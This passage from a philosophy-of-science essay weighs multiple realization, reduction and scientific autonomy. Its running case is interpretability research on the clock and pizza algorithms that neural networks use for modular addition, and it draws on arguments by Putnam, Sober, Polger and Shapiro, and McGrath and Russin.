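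### Same behavior from different algorithms

When two networks share only their behavior, that behavior could still be identical to one mechanism within each type of structure. Temperature, for example, is one thing in a gas, another in a solid, where molecules can only vibrate in place, and something else in a plasma. Even a vacuum can have a temperature, although it contains no molecules. Reductionists such as Churchland and Bickle accept a separate identity for each domain. By the same reasoning, modular addition could be the clock algorithm in networks of one design and the pizza algorithm in those of another.

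Temperature remains a scientific kind across these domains partly because thermodynamics has laws that hold in all of them, such as the law about which way heat flows. Colin Klein argued in 2008 that many multiply realized kinds have no such laws. Engineers call both steel and glass brittle, but few discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass. Modular addition falls between temperature and brittleness, because only some findings about it carry over from one design to another. In the designs that researchers have compared, the number of frequencies tends to grow with the logarithm of the modulus, but only the simple pizza design fails on nearly opposite numbers.

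Putnam offered a different reason to stay at the higher level. Suppose a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg slightly under an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam held that the shapes and rigidity of the objects explain this, and that a calculation from the positions of all their molecules would be a "terrible" explanation, if it explained anything at all. The explanation based on shape is better because it is more general.

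Sober replied that scientists want depth as well as generality, and that there is no objective rule for trading one against the other. A molecular account of the peg contains more detail than most people want, but unlike the peg's color, that detail is relevant to the outcome. He also supposes that cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens. "She smoked" and "she inhaled the first carcinogen" could then both explain a case of lung cancer, and an oncologist would be foolish to refuse the more detailed explanation just because other smokers inhaled something else. Similarly, "the network adds on circles" and "the network averages two points and doubles the angle" are both true of a pizza network, so a researcher can accept both.

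Details matter more when the realizers differ in how reliably they produce the effect. Sober showed that the probability in a higher-level law is then a weighted average. If a kind P has two realizers, A₁ and A₂, the probability that it produces Q is

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P)

Suppose a little noise makes clock networks get 1 percent of certain sums wrong and pizza networks 9 percent. If 70 percent of networks are clocks and 30 percent are pizzas, the overall error rate is 3.4 percent. If a new training method reverses those proportions, the rate rises to 6.6 percent, although neither algorithm has become less accurate. This higher-level rate depends on the mix of algorithms, so it is not a stable fact about networks that add. For this reason, Sober doubts that such a probability expresses a law.

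The formula implies that higher-level laws of this statistical kind are most reliable when every system has the same realizer or when the realizers do the job equally well. Convergence therefore makes the higher level easier to reduce and its generalizations more dependable, two effects that people usually assign to opposite sides of the debate.

Polger and Shapiro think Putnam's explanation of why a square peg won't fit a round hole is so general because it is mostly geometry. A square with one-inch sides does not fit inside a circle one inch across, whatever they are made of. They compare Marc Lange's example of a mother who cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. The same is true of 23 melons, but nobody would infer that strawberries and melons both realize a special kind of thing that cannot be divided by three.

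Much of the generality in the work on modular addition is of this type. If numbers are represented as angles on a circle, turning through two of the angles in succession gives the numbers' modular sum. This is a theorem, and it holds for clock networks, pizza networks and hands on a clock face. It explains why any system that places numbers on a circle in this way has a method of modular addition available to it. It is an empirical fact that so many trained networks do place numbers this way, and only this fact bears on whether they share a realizer.

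Modest identity theory is compatible with some divergence. Clock and pizza networks, if both exist, would be one case of multiple realization. The theory is threatened only if such cases are so common that identities explain little in the best overall model. Umut Baysan objected in 2018 that this standard favors identity theorists, because functionalists must defend a claim about all psychological kinds and identity theorists only a claim about some. But a claim about the best overall model is more demanding than he allows. Supporting or refuting it would require a broad survey of mechanisms, and interpretability researchers have so far studied only a few favorite examples.

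### Multiple realization and the two kinds of autonomy

Debates about reduction are often debates about whether a science is autonomous. McGrath and Russin argue that philosophers have conflated two kinds of autonomy. In their view, multiple realization supports ontological autonomy but gives scientists no reason to ignore the realizers, as methodological autonomy would require.

They explain the difference with chess. People play chess with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand and on computer screens, so a pawn is not identical to any type of physical object. Someone who studies strategy can ignore what the pawns are made of because they already know the rules, not because of multiple realization. An observer who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from the physical pieces. Eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move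 in the same way. A game played with coconuts would lack this clue, but the clue would still be useful with an ordinary set.

Cognitive scientists are in the position of the observer, since nobody has given them the rules of the mind. They care whether a particular realizer is interpretable, meaning that they can extract a functional description from it, not how many other realizers there might be. McGrath and Russin use this to answer Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks might be mere implementations of a symbolic system and so of no interest to psychologists. Even if a language model does implement the rules of syntax, its inner workings might show that the rules differ from what linguists had supposed.

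Researchers knew the modular addition function in every detail before anyone trained a network on it, but they discovered the pizza algorithm only by looking inside the networks. A network's architecture can also rule out algorithms. For example, constant attention cannot do the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires. He et al. describe this as one level of analysis constraining another, where knowledge of the task narrows the search for algorithms and knowledge of the physical system narrows it further to those the system could run.

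McGrath and Russin also speculate that methodological autonomy could be false in a stronger sense, because scientists who work only from the top down might never succeed. Engineers have made progress by letting large networks find their own solutions, while hand-built theories of cognition have mostly failed to produce working systems, and the same may be true of explanation. But an explanation can be useful because it simplifies, even if nobody could build a working system from it.

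### Whether convergence removes either kind of autonomy

Even if multiple realization supports ontological autonomy, convergence among trained networks is not enough to remove that autonomy. Removing it would require the higher-level kind to be identical to the circuit, so the two would have to occur together in every possible case, and a sample of trained networks leaves out systems that nobody has built. The hand-set curve circuit in InceptionV1 shows that realizers need not come from training.

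Even a perfect correlation between mental states and brain states would not make them identical. Kim pointed out that a dualist could accept that each mental state always occurs with one particular brain state, and regard the two as distinct properties joined by a law of nature. Putnam went further in a footnote that Sober quotes, claiming that psychological states would not be identical to their physical realizations even if only ordinary living tissue could realize them, because the identification would have no explanatory value in psychology. On this view, convergence could never threaten the autonomy of psychology, but multiple realizability was never the real argument for that autonomy either. Sober finds it unclear how Putnam could justify calling the physical description irrelevant if it applied to exactly the same creatures as the psychological one.

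Convergence removes one common reason for believing in ontological autonomy within a structure type. If nearly all networks of one design use the same circuit for a task, a defender of autonomy can no longer cite differences between their circuits, and has to appeal to other designs, merely possible systems or explanatory value.

A weaker form of reduction holds regardless of how much the networks have in common. Sober notes that anyone who accepts multiple realizability already assumes that lower-level properties determine higher-level ones. If every physical event also has a physical cause, then physics can in principle explain each individual occurrence that psychology explains, which is "reductionism of a sort". For example, an artificial network's weights and input determine the score it gives to every possible answer, and a researcher can calculate those scores step by step without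 knowing what any feature means.

Convergence has a less straightforward effect on method. Methodological autonomy combines the claim that scientists can ignore realizers with the claim that they must. Convergence counts against the second claim, because what researchers learn from one network will probably hold for related networks, whereas with many realizers each new network might require a fresh investigation. Similarly, if every chess set had the same carved pieces, an observer who worked out the rules from one set could rely on the same clues with any other.

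On the other hand, convergence makes it safer to ignore realizers once someone has studied them. When all the networks of a design work the same way, their behavior in new situations should be similar too, and a researcher who has tested a few can predict the rest without examining their internals. Polger and Shapiro's identity theory allows this kind of independence. Following James Woodward's account of causation, they hold that something is a cause if intervening on it changes the effect. Psychologists can find such causes among mental states and neuroscientists can find them among neural states, and both give real explanations even if the states are identical.

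Studying only behavior is risky when networks use different mechanisms for the same task. Suppose two networks pass every test on a set of sums, and a researcher then adds noise to their embeddings. If both use the clock algorithm, the results for one are a good guide to the other. If one uses a simple pizza algorithm with few circles, it will begin to fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle, and the researcher could not have predicted this from its earlier answers. Variety among realizers is the reason to study them in this case, although Fodor's followers took such variety as a reason to leave them to other sciences.
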